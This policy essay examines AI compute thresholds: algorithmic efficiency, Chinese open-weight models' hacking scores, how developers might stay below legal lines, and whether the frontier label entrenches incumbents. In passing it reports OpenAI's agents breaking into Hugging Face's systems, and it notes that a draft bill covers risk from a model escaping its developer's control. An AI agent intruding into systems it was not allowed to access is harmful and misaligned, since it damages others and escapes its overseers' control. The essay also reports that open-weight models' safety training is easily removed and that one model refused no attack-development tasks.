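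Most other estimates are closer to eight months than to 16. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated an improvement of about three times a year. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says in its *Kimi K3* announcement that the 2026 model uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as the company's model from a year earlier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) could account for a gain of about 3,360 times over a decade, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000 times. The last column below counts from Biden's October 2023 order.

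| Basis for the estimate | Halving time | Time to fall tenfold | When 10^25 matches the old 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 16 months | 53 months | March 2028 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 10 months | 34 months | August 2026 |
| Moonshot AI, comparing its own models | 9 months | 30 months | April 2026 |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 25 months | November 2025 |

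By three of the four estimates, a developer using a tenth of the compute in the American threshold can now match what a model at the threshold could have done when Biden signed his order. The estimates exclude any gains from distillation and inference compute.

These rates may not hold in the future or for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Developers cannot make that switch again, so progress may be slower until somebody finds another idea as good. The gains also depend on scale, and may have been only about 20-fold in ten years for very small training runs of 10^16 operations. Efficiency has helped large developers much more than small ones, so it is unlikely to put dangerous models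 within reach of hobbyists as quickly as the table might suggest.

Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer can therefore fall further behind the frontier in compute each year and still build a more capable model than it could the year before.

### Does compute still predict danger?

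Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds were a mistake from the start. She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and says that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. No deployed model met the criteria in Biden's executive order, so its threshold rested on a belief about what future models would do. Regulators could have been examining the harms of existing models instead.

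The models of 2025 and 2026 support much of this. Grok 4 is the largest known training run, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Comparisons between years are worse for compute. OpenAI trained the original GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, on Epoch AI's estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek says that its V4 Pro model, from April 2026, uses 49 billion parameters at a time. The Decoder gives its training data as 33 trillion tokens, and the standard shortcut then puts its pre-training at

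6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than half of GPT-4's total. Yet the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than two years after GPT-4.

A model's general ability also doesn't reliably predict how dangerous it is in a particular area. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on two benchmarks of professional work when it came out in July 2026. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s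 Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

But compute still helps predict who will reach a dangerous ability first. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the most capable have always been closed models, which only their developers can run. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how these developers have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals, which are short of advanced chips because of American export controls. The closed-model developers also have advantages such as money and experienced staff, so compute may not be the only reason they lead.

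Hooker's criticism therefore applies most strongly to fixed thresholds, which California, New York and Illinois all chose. Compute gives a rough ranking of models trained at about the same time, but it is much less useful for comparing a model from 2026 with one from 2023.

### Open-weight models from China

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) uses DeepSeek, whose open-weight models anyone can download and run on their own computers, as its example of a developer that the new law would miss. CAISI had found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack and to talk out of their safety rules than similar American ones. This finding is evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't show that the models could do much harm once somebody got around them.

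Newer Chinese models are more capable, but most of those with published details are still far below 10^26. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters. The last row of this table assumes that Moonshot trained K3 on as much data as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

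| Model | Released | Estimated pre-training compute | Share of the American threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 21% |

Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 in pre-training. That is more than half of the world's usable text, based on an estimate of 300 trillion tokens cited in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Later training also counts towards the total, but on the table's assumption it would have to use about four times as much compute as pre-training for the total to reach 10^26.

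The EU's threshold does better here. Kimi K3 probably exceeds it. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls just below it on pre-training compute alone, but the AI Act counts compute from all stages of training. If later stages made up 20% of the total, as Erben and colleagues reported for DeepSeek's R1, V4 Pro would have used about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold.

Government tests in 2026 also found more evidence of danger than those of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On the main attack-building benchmark, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software attacks, and it answered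 sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The biology test is weaker evidence because it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The test networks had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

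Moonshot AI itself tried to limit the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, by removing data about hacking from the training material. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, so Moonshot may have avoided extending the absolute frontier and still released a model that is very capable at hacking.

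How worrying this is depends on whether a model's danger is absolute or relative to the best closed models. If defenders use the best closed models to find and fix their weaknesses first, an open model that arrives six months later does less harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. But many organisations take longer than six months to fix their software, and a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would also be dangerous however far ahead the best closed model was.

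According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the five most used models on OpenRouter in July 2026 were open-weight models from five Chinese companies. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. The five Chinese models fall outside the American compute tests, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews do not cover open models so far either.

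A lower threshold would not necessarily solve this, because an American state would struggle to enforce it against a Beijing company that does little business in that state. China could act more easily, and in October it proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malware.

### Well-funded laboratories with little revenue

Z.ai also shows how a revenue test can miss a serious developer. CAISI reports that the company had $105 million in revenue in 2025, about a fifth of the $500 million required for the higher tier in California, New York and Illinois. Investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, so it could raise far more money than it earns from customers.

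Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will earn about $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. California's tiers depend on revenue from the previous calendar year, so Z.ai could not enter the higher tier before 2029, even if it released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations much sooner. Until then it would have only the lower tier's duties, which do not include a safety framework.

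The evidence of danger here concerns GLM-5.2, not Z.ai's finances. CAISI doesn't report how much compute was used to train the model, and if it was less than 10^26 FLOP, the revenue test doesn't affect the model. The gap will matter once a company like Z.ai crosses the compute threshold.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied. The post mentions that the compute was split one quarter to three quarters, and the larger share was apparently Cursor's own training. Moonshot had built K2.5 by training Kimi K2 further, so K2.5 took at least 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the larger share was Cursor's, the company added at least 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of at least 1.2 × 10^25.

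Cursor would then have used about three times the original compute, well over the EU's one-third threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model. If the split were reversed, it would have used exactly a third. The American threshold is much higher, and the combined total may be far below it. This case is evidence of a gap in the rules but not of danger, because Composer is a tool for writing software and Kimi K2.5 was not a leading model for hacking. CAISI found that a closely related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was worse than older American models at hacking and software engineering tasks.

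A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but Britain's AI Security Institute says that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. No workable compute threshold would catch them, because removing the refusals takes so little compute. Before the original developer releases the weights, a regulator would have to ask it how the model behaves without safeguards.

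### Models built for biology

Epoch AI looked for biological models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. One of the largest is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The standard shortcut gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is about 22 times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order, but only about 2% of the general threshold. Companies would have had to report a model like Evo 2 under the order. California's law, which applies only to models trained on broad data, does not cover it.

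The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, so that the model would be less useful for designing them. This precaution shows that the developers took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that a model trained on those viruses too would help anyone make a weapon. Someone who designed a dangerous virus would still have to build and test it in a laboratory. The rules clearly omit these models, but the evidence that they are dangerous is weaker than it is for open-weight models that can already attack computers.

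## Can AI developers arrange their work to stay outside the line?

An AI developer can end up below a compute threshold without trying to. Dean Ball made this argument in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, before he and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. A bank that stays below an asset threshold gives up growth, which banks generally want. But compute costs money, so developers will use less of it whenever they can get the same results, and a threshold just gives them another reason to.

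Ball's example was Cohere, which makes language models for businesses. About a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cohere had a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so Cohere had a good reason to build one regardless of the law.

It is hard to prove that a developer meant to avoid a threshold. A developer that cuts a planned training run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 0.9 × 10^26 saves a quarter of the computing bill and stays out of California's category. Its records might look the same whichever reason mattered more. A ban on deliberate avoidance would therefore be hard to enforce, and it could punish developers who were trying to be efficient.

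Staying below the line does little harm if the resulting model is weaker, and Heim and Koessler expect it to be weaker when a developer's methods stay the same. Staying below matters when a developer uses less training compute and still gets an equally capable model.

### Longer thinking in place of more training

One way to stay below a training compute threshold is to let a model use more compute when it answers, known as inference compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute this could replace. A model that uses 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request than is usual for its size can generally match a model trained with about 100 times more compute. Beyond that, performance usually levels off. Maths and coding are exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace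 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. These figures are rough because they come from experiments not designed to measure how inference compute substitutes for training compute.

Newer papers agree that developers can trade training compute for inference compute, but they find more limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the two as roughly substitutable on reasoning tasks, though using more inference makes answers slower. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a system that produces many answers and uses a second model to pick the best. Extra inference was a better use of compute than extra training only when the second model judged well and the task was fairly easy. In the simple mathematical model in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), more training also makes each additional attempt at a problem more useful. If real systems behave this way,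 a developer that cuts training will also get less out of inference.

The extra inference also costs money every time someone uses the model. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) compares the total compute with and without the exchange. In simplified form, the exchange saves compute only if

I ÷ T < (1 − r) ÷ (λ − 1)

Here T is the compute needed to train the larger model, and I is the compute that model would use to answer requests before its developer replaces it. The smaller model needs a fraction r of the larger model's training compute and λ times its compute per answer.

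In Pistillo and Villalobos's general estimate, r is 0.01. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute normally uses about a tenth as much per answer, so multiplying that by 100 to 1,000 gives a λ of 10 to 100. The exchange then saves compute only if the larger model would have used less than 11% as much compute on answers as on training, or less than 1% at the higher λ. Popular models can use more compute on answers than on training, so the exchange would greatly increase their developers' total compute use.

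The calculation is different for someone who needs only a few very good answers. Running a small model for a long time to find one serious software flaw could be worth the cost, and the model's training compute would not show that it could be used this way.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting unusually high inference compute into its training equivalent. By their estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 1,000 times the normal inference compute would count as a 10^26 model. But users and other companies can also decide how long a model runs, so its developer may not know in advance how much inference compute it will use. *Beyond Training* found that neither the EU's threshold, nor Biden's repealed order, nor the UK's emerging code addresses inference compute.

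### Learning from a larger model

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten, which is probably too high for a typical case. In one comparison they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. The larger estimate relies partly on examples of small models distilled from much larger ones, and the small models are not necessarily as capable.

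In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned considers a company that offers only the smaller model in the EU, not the large one. Harned doubts that this would reliably avoid the EU's duties, because the AI Act also lets benchmarks and other indicators show that a model has high-impact capabilities. This safeguard against avoidance depends on the Commission noticing the model and testing it.

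California's law treats the same case differently. If the large model took more than 10^26 operations, the company would stay in the category even if it never released that model. The smaller model, however, would not count as a frontier model or need its own transparency report. A company that distilled another developer's model could stay out of the category, as it could in New York after legislators dropped the distillation clause.

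CERRE's policy paper *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) predicts that the problem will grow because developers increasingly build models using the outputs of other models. The compute behind a model's abilities is then spread across several companies, and no single total includes all of it.

### Training in several places or stages

The legal thresholds count operations wherever they take place, so splitting a training run among several data centres does not reduce the total, but it could make the run harder for outsiders to notice. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training weakens the first condition.

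*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that splitting up training has become much more feasible, but leaves open whether anyone is likely to do it to avoid oversight. Rahman finds that the cost rises much faster than the amount of compute when the sites are small and poorly connected. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball writes that he does not worry much about leading companies hiding compute this way. A single site may not have enough electricity for them, so using several would not by itself be evidence of avoidance.

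Legislators can address training in stages more easily. Biden's order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, which left room to argue that a developer could train a model below it and improve the model later. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, settles this by including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail on what to include in the total.

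| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including data the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating data that is publicly available | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Counts | Not mentioned separately |
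| Training the larger model used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Research that only teaches the staff better methods | Need not count | Not mentioned |

The last row follows from Ball's point about efficiency. A company can use a lot of compute to find a better training method, but only the training run that uses the method counts toward the model's official total. Any other rule would be hard to apply, because one discovery can improve dozens of later models. But this rule favours companies that can afford a lot of research, since they can build more capable models with the same official total.

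Counting every later change also has a cost, because developers fine-tune models constantly. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They start from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. They treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect, and the compute needed for it is

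0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount, or 14.4% more. The weakness of this rule is that fine-tuning for a narrow purpose can make a model much better at one dangerous task while hardly changing its average error.

### Dividing a company

A company might avoid a rule based on revenue or spending by splitting into smaller companies. California prevents the simplest version of this by adding the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or indirectly. If a group with $20 billion in annual revenue moves its AI work into a subsidiary that earns $50 million, the subsidiary still exceeds the $500 million threshold for the higher tier.

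Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American courts and regulators already have ways to look past formal company structures. For example, labour law can treat several connected firms as one employer, and banking rules have tests for common control. They think bad-faith restructuring would be especially obvious in AI because so few companies are at the frontier.

They are probably right about a company that splits itself up, but partnerships are less clear. California's definition of an affiliate does not state how large an ownership stake amounts to control. A start-up could get most of its money and computing power from a large technology company that owns a minority stake, and that company's revenue might not count. Such a deal could have nothing to do with regulation, because large technology companies often invest in start-ups without taking them over.

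### Is there any evidence of avoidance?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a developer limiting its compute to escape an AI law. The papers that warn about avoidance describe an incentive and possible methods but give no example of a company doing it.

GPT-5's estimated training compute gives little reason to think OpenAI was avoiding a legal threshold. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI trained the model with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about two-thirds of the American threshold. But no American law with that threshold was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, because Trump had repealed Biden's order and Newsom had not yet signed SB 53. The estimate is also more than six times the EU's threshold, which evidently did not limit how much compute OpenAI used.

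DeepSeek's V4 Pro is closer, with estimated pre-training compute only 3% below the EU threshold. But later training probably takes the total over it, and export controls give DeepSeek a strong reason to save compute regardless of the threshold.

A company might also delay or cancel a model's release in the EU. That would be weak evidence of threshold avoidance, because privacy and competition law can delay products too. The model's compute would stay the same, and the company would give up EU customers to avoid the duties.

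Open lobbying is the clearest sign that companies or their allies dislike the threshold. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks the EU to raise its threshold and argues that nobody can separate out the compute used for synthetic data that ends up in a training set. If the EU accepted both points, some models would leave the category without any change to how developers train them.

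The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that avoidance is not happening, because bunching would be very hard to see. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 15 new models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in 2026. If those models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the number within 30% below the American threshold is

15 × log10(1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 2.3

The forecasts imply about two models in a band just below the compute threshold and about two in an equally wide band just above it. Economists who found bunching among American banks had hundreds of observations. With so few models, one developer's decision would change the whole pattern, and outsiders' estimates of a model's compute can easily be wrong by more than the width of the band.

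Official figures would only partly help. Under the EU's 30% margin, a provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually took 1.1 × 10^25. However, the European Commission expects providers to document their method and assumptions, which an investigator could check. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models and fine their providers. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the factors for reviewing the definitions in California's law include whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders mostly cannot verify this without access to developers' records.

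### Do frontier developers gain too much from scale?

The best reason to expect little avoidance among the leading companies is that they want to train models far above the thresholds. Ball accepts that they aim for massive scale even while they try to use compute efficiently. He and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold legislators might set today.

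Pistillo and Villalobos's scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much worse a model would perform if its developer used less compute to stay below the line. A developer that would otherwise use 5 × 10^26 operations would have about 27% more prediction error if it stopped at 10^26. No leading company would accept that to avoid reporting requirements. But a developer that would otherwise use 1.14 × 10^26 would have only about 2% more error, close to the smallest difference researchers can detect. As with banks, even a light rule could persuade a developer just above the line to stay below it.

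California's rule also reduces the incentive to stay below the threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained one model above the threshold, so keeping its next model below it avoids only that model's duties. The incentive is strongest for a company that has never crossed the threshold, and it would grow considerably if crossing meant applying for a licence, as under the MONITOR Act, instead of filing a report.

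## Does the frontier label help the companies that carry it, and where does it send scrutiny?

A category can entrench its members by giving them an advantage over similar firms outside it. David Sacks, an investor who used to advise President Trump on AI, thinks safety rules for frontier AI would do this for Anthropic. In October 2025, while still at the White House, he accused the company of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

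Complying with safety rules can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's income. The label might also win buyers' trust and give a company a say in the next set of rules. Under the feedback test, these effects count as entrenchment only if labelled firms gain more than similar firms just outside the category.

### What Anthropic's draft bill would cover

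On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks responded on X the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his post, in which he accepts that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". But he objected to its threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California, New York and Illinois, and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models.

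The draft is based on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June, which combines a compute threshold with a financial one. Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

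Four hypothetical developers show how much depends on whether the draft keeps the money test.

| Developer | 10^25 test alone | June framework | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million AI revenue, $60 million research budget | In | Out | Out |
| Retailer: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $50 million AI revenue, $300 million AI research budget | In | Out | Out |
| Software firm: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million AI revenue, $200 million research budget | In | In | Out |
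| Laboratory: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1.5 billion research budget | In | In | In, lower tier |

With both conditions in place, Sacks's warning is wrong about today's start-ups. In *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, The Next Web expected the framework's combined test to capture only a small number of developers. Sacks would be right about a bill that used compute alone, because on Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the lower threshold would cover about three times as many models by the end of 2026, and many start-ups could afford to cross it.

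Companies like the software firm in the table still partly justify his word "eventually". The framework adjusts its $500 million figure for inflation, but AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. If most software comes to include AI, many ordinary software companies could pass $500 million in AI revenue, and some will train or heavily modify a model. Cursor's Composer 2.5 may already have taken more than 10^25 operations to train, if Moonshot's original training counts towards the total.

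The laboratory in the table would also have the full set of duties under the framework, because its research spending alone qualifies it. This would close the gap the state laws leave for developers without revenue.

### What compliance would cost

Neither EconoTimes' account of Sacks's objection nor Anthropic's framework puts a price on compliance, so the size of the burden is uncertain. The framework's duties include a published safety framework, a risk report every six months, an independent evaluator, regular tests of the company's defences against theft, and a yearly certificate of compliance. Most of this work does not grow with the number of customers. Suppose it costs $10 million a year:

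- A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half of its revenue on it.
- A company at the $500 million threshold would spend 2%.
- Anthropic would spend about 0.015%, based on the annual revenue rate of $65 billion that Kahn (2026) gives in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

Compliance costs burden smaller firms more, as Sacks argues, but the revenue test limits that burden. A firm at the $500 million threshold would have to spend $25 million a year on compliance to reach 5% of revenue. Companies' estimates of these costs may also be too high, because banks' estimates were usually much larger than the costs Alvero and colleagues inferred from the banks' behaviour.

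Established companies have a further advantage because they already do much of the required work. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Compliance adds little to these companies' costs, while a newcomer that crosses the threshold has to build the same systems from scratch, with money it might rather spend on its next model.

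This does not prove that the law was designed to protect anyone. The companies that wrote the first safety frameworks also had the most capable models, so legislators had few other examples to copy. The technology industry was also divided over SB 53. The California Assembly's September 2025 analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. Three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

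Defenders of thresholds reply that the alternatives would be worse for small firms, because a threshold limits testing to companies that can pay for it. Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that if regulators instead measured every new model's dangerous capabilities directly, developers would have to run thousands of expensive evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk, and only the largest companies could afford this testing.

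That is a good argument for having a threshold, but it doesn't settle where to set it. The essay assumed that the threshold would slowly rise and cover only a handful of the largest developers. Anthropic's proposed compute threshold of 10^25 is lower than those already in American law, and only the money test keeps small developers out. Anthropic has raised the revenue cut-off in that test. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, gave about $100 million as an example, a fifth of the current figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics in August 2026 that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, according to Kahn.

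Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability than through an approval regime. Liability applies to every company, so it creates no privileged category. But it works badly against a small company that could cause a huge loss. A start-up with $20 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage, and its owners would lose only their investment. The owners of Britain's energy suppliers had the same limit on their losses, or "free bet", before 2021.

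### Do customers care about the label?

A company in California's category could in theory advertise that it meets the state's safety rules, and a cautious buyer might prefer it, but there is little sign of this so far. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, starting just as SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the entrenchment case, but Kahn attributes the growth partly to strong demand for the company's coding tools, which would have attracted customers under any law.

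Developers outside the American category have also done well, as Z.ai's growth and the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter show. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can easily switch models and may care more about price than about safety reports. Banks, hospitals and governments might choose differently, so their contracts would be a better test of whether the label helps.

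Being prominent has also had drawbacks. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kahn reports that the British government then began to assess the economic and security risks of losing access to American frontier models. A foreign customer might reasonably conclude that depending on a model that governments watch less closely is safer.

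### A part in writing the rules

The evidence of influence over legislation is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic get a hearing in Congress that a start-up with ten employees rarely gets. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that would build on recent and pending state laws. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that in the same week the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders and the draft of the Great American AI Act appeared. Anthropic sent its draft bill to a small number of congressional offices.

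CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Lobbying could explain this, but legislators who are unsure what works may also prefer rules that somebody has already tried. Either way, the practices of today's leading companies become the standard that later arrivals must meet.

Anthropic's draft would have limited the government's power to block models, which is more valuable to developers than a familiar standard. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would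 have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim adds that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, and that the draft would stop states from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

These terms would shelter companies from the kind of sudden intervention Anthropic faced in June. They come closer to a certificate than anything in the state laws, because the category would bring legal protection as well as burdens. Anthropic's own June framework was more cautious. It opposed overriding state law without a rigorous federal regime, and it would not have let compliance give companies immunity or a safe harbour from liability under state law.

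The draft was also less strict about evaluators than the framework. In June Anthropic had warned about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and sometimes assign them at random. The October draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Cheap audits would reduce the burden on small firms but make the label a poor guide for customers.

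Anthropic's access did not let it control the outcome. Safety advocates attacked the draft within days, and Cimino promised to revise its language on state laws. By early December, the three stronger proposals in Congress had taken the opposite position from the draft on blocking models and overriding state laws, the points on which the draft would have protected Anthropic most.

### Who gets tested, and who doesn't

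Government testers did examine developers outside the legal categories in 2026. The British and American institutes tested models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, including two, Kimi K3 and V4 Pro, that were probably well below the American compute threshold. This is evidence against the displacement worry, which is that attention to labelled companies leaves less for everyone else.

Private assessments have also covered developers outside the frontier label. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own, published evaluations of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for summer 2025 graded seven companies on their safety practices: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations, which ends at about the same time, includes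 12 developers, so at least five of them did not receive a grade.

The Chinese companies are a special case because their rivalry with American companies gives governments a reason to study them, and because anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission. Neither applies to a smaller company that keeps its weights private. A company that modifies an open model can also escape notice, because people may assume that tests of the original still apply. None of these government assessments covers Cursor's Composer 2.5 or the biological model Evo 2, and no similar rivalry draws attention to them.

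This makes strong displacement unlikely, but a weaker version remains possible. Scrutiny seems to depend on fame, geopolitical interest and ease of access at least as much as on legal categories. A dangerous model from an obscure company with private weights would be the easiest to miss, and would be easy to miss even if no law used the word "frontier".

To test properly whether the categories displace scrutiny from some developers to others, we would need each institute's record of staff time by developer, including tests it chose not to publish, from before and after the categories were introduced. Counts of published reports can mislead because an institute may test a cooperative company every month and publish one summary, but publish a long report about a foreign company it has tested once.

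### Why six companies went to the White House

Outsiders were already watching most of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment. Five are on the 2025 safety index, counting Google DeepMind as Google. The sixth, Nvidia, is a strange choice if the purpose was to gather the developers of the most dangerous models.

Nvidia's chips do most of the world's AI training, and the company also releases models of its own. The White House does not seem to have included it as part of an effort to sign up everyone who controls the supply of computing power, because Microsoft and Amazon run many of the data centres that AI developers rely on and did not sign. The White House most likely invited prominent companies whose leaders it was already dealing with, although this is a guess based on who signed.

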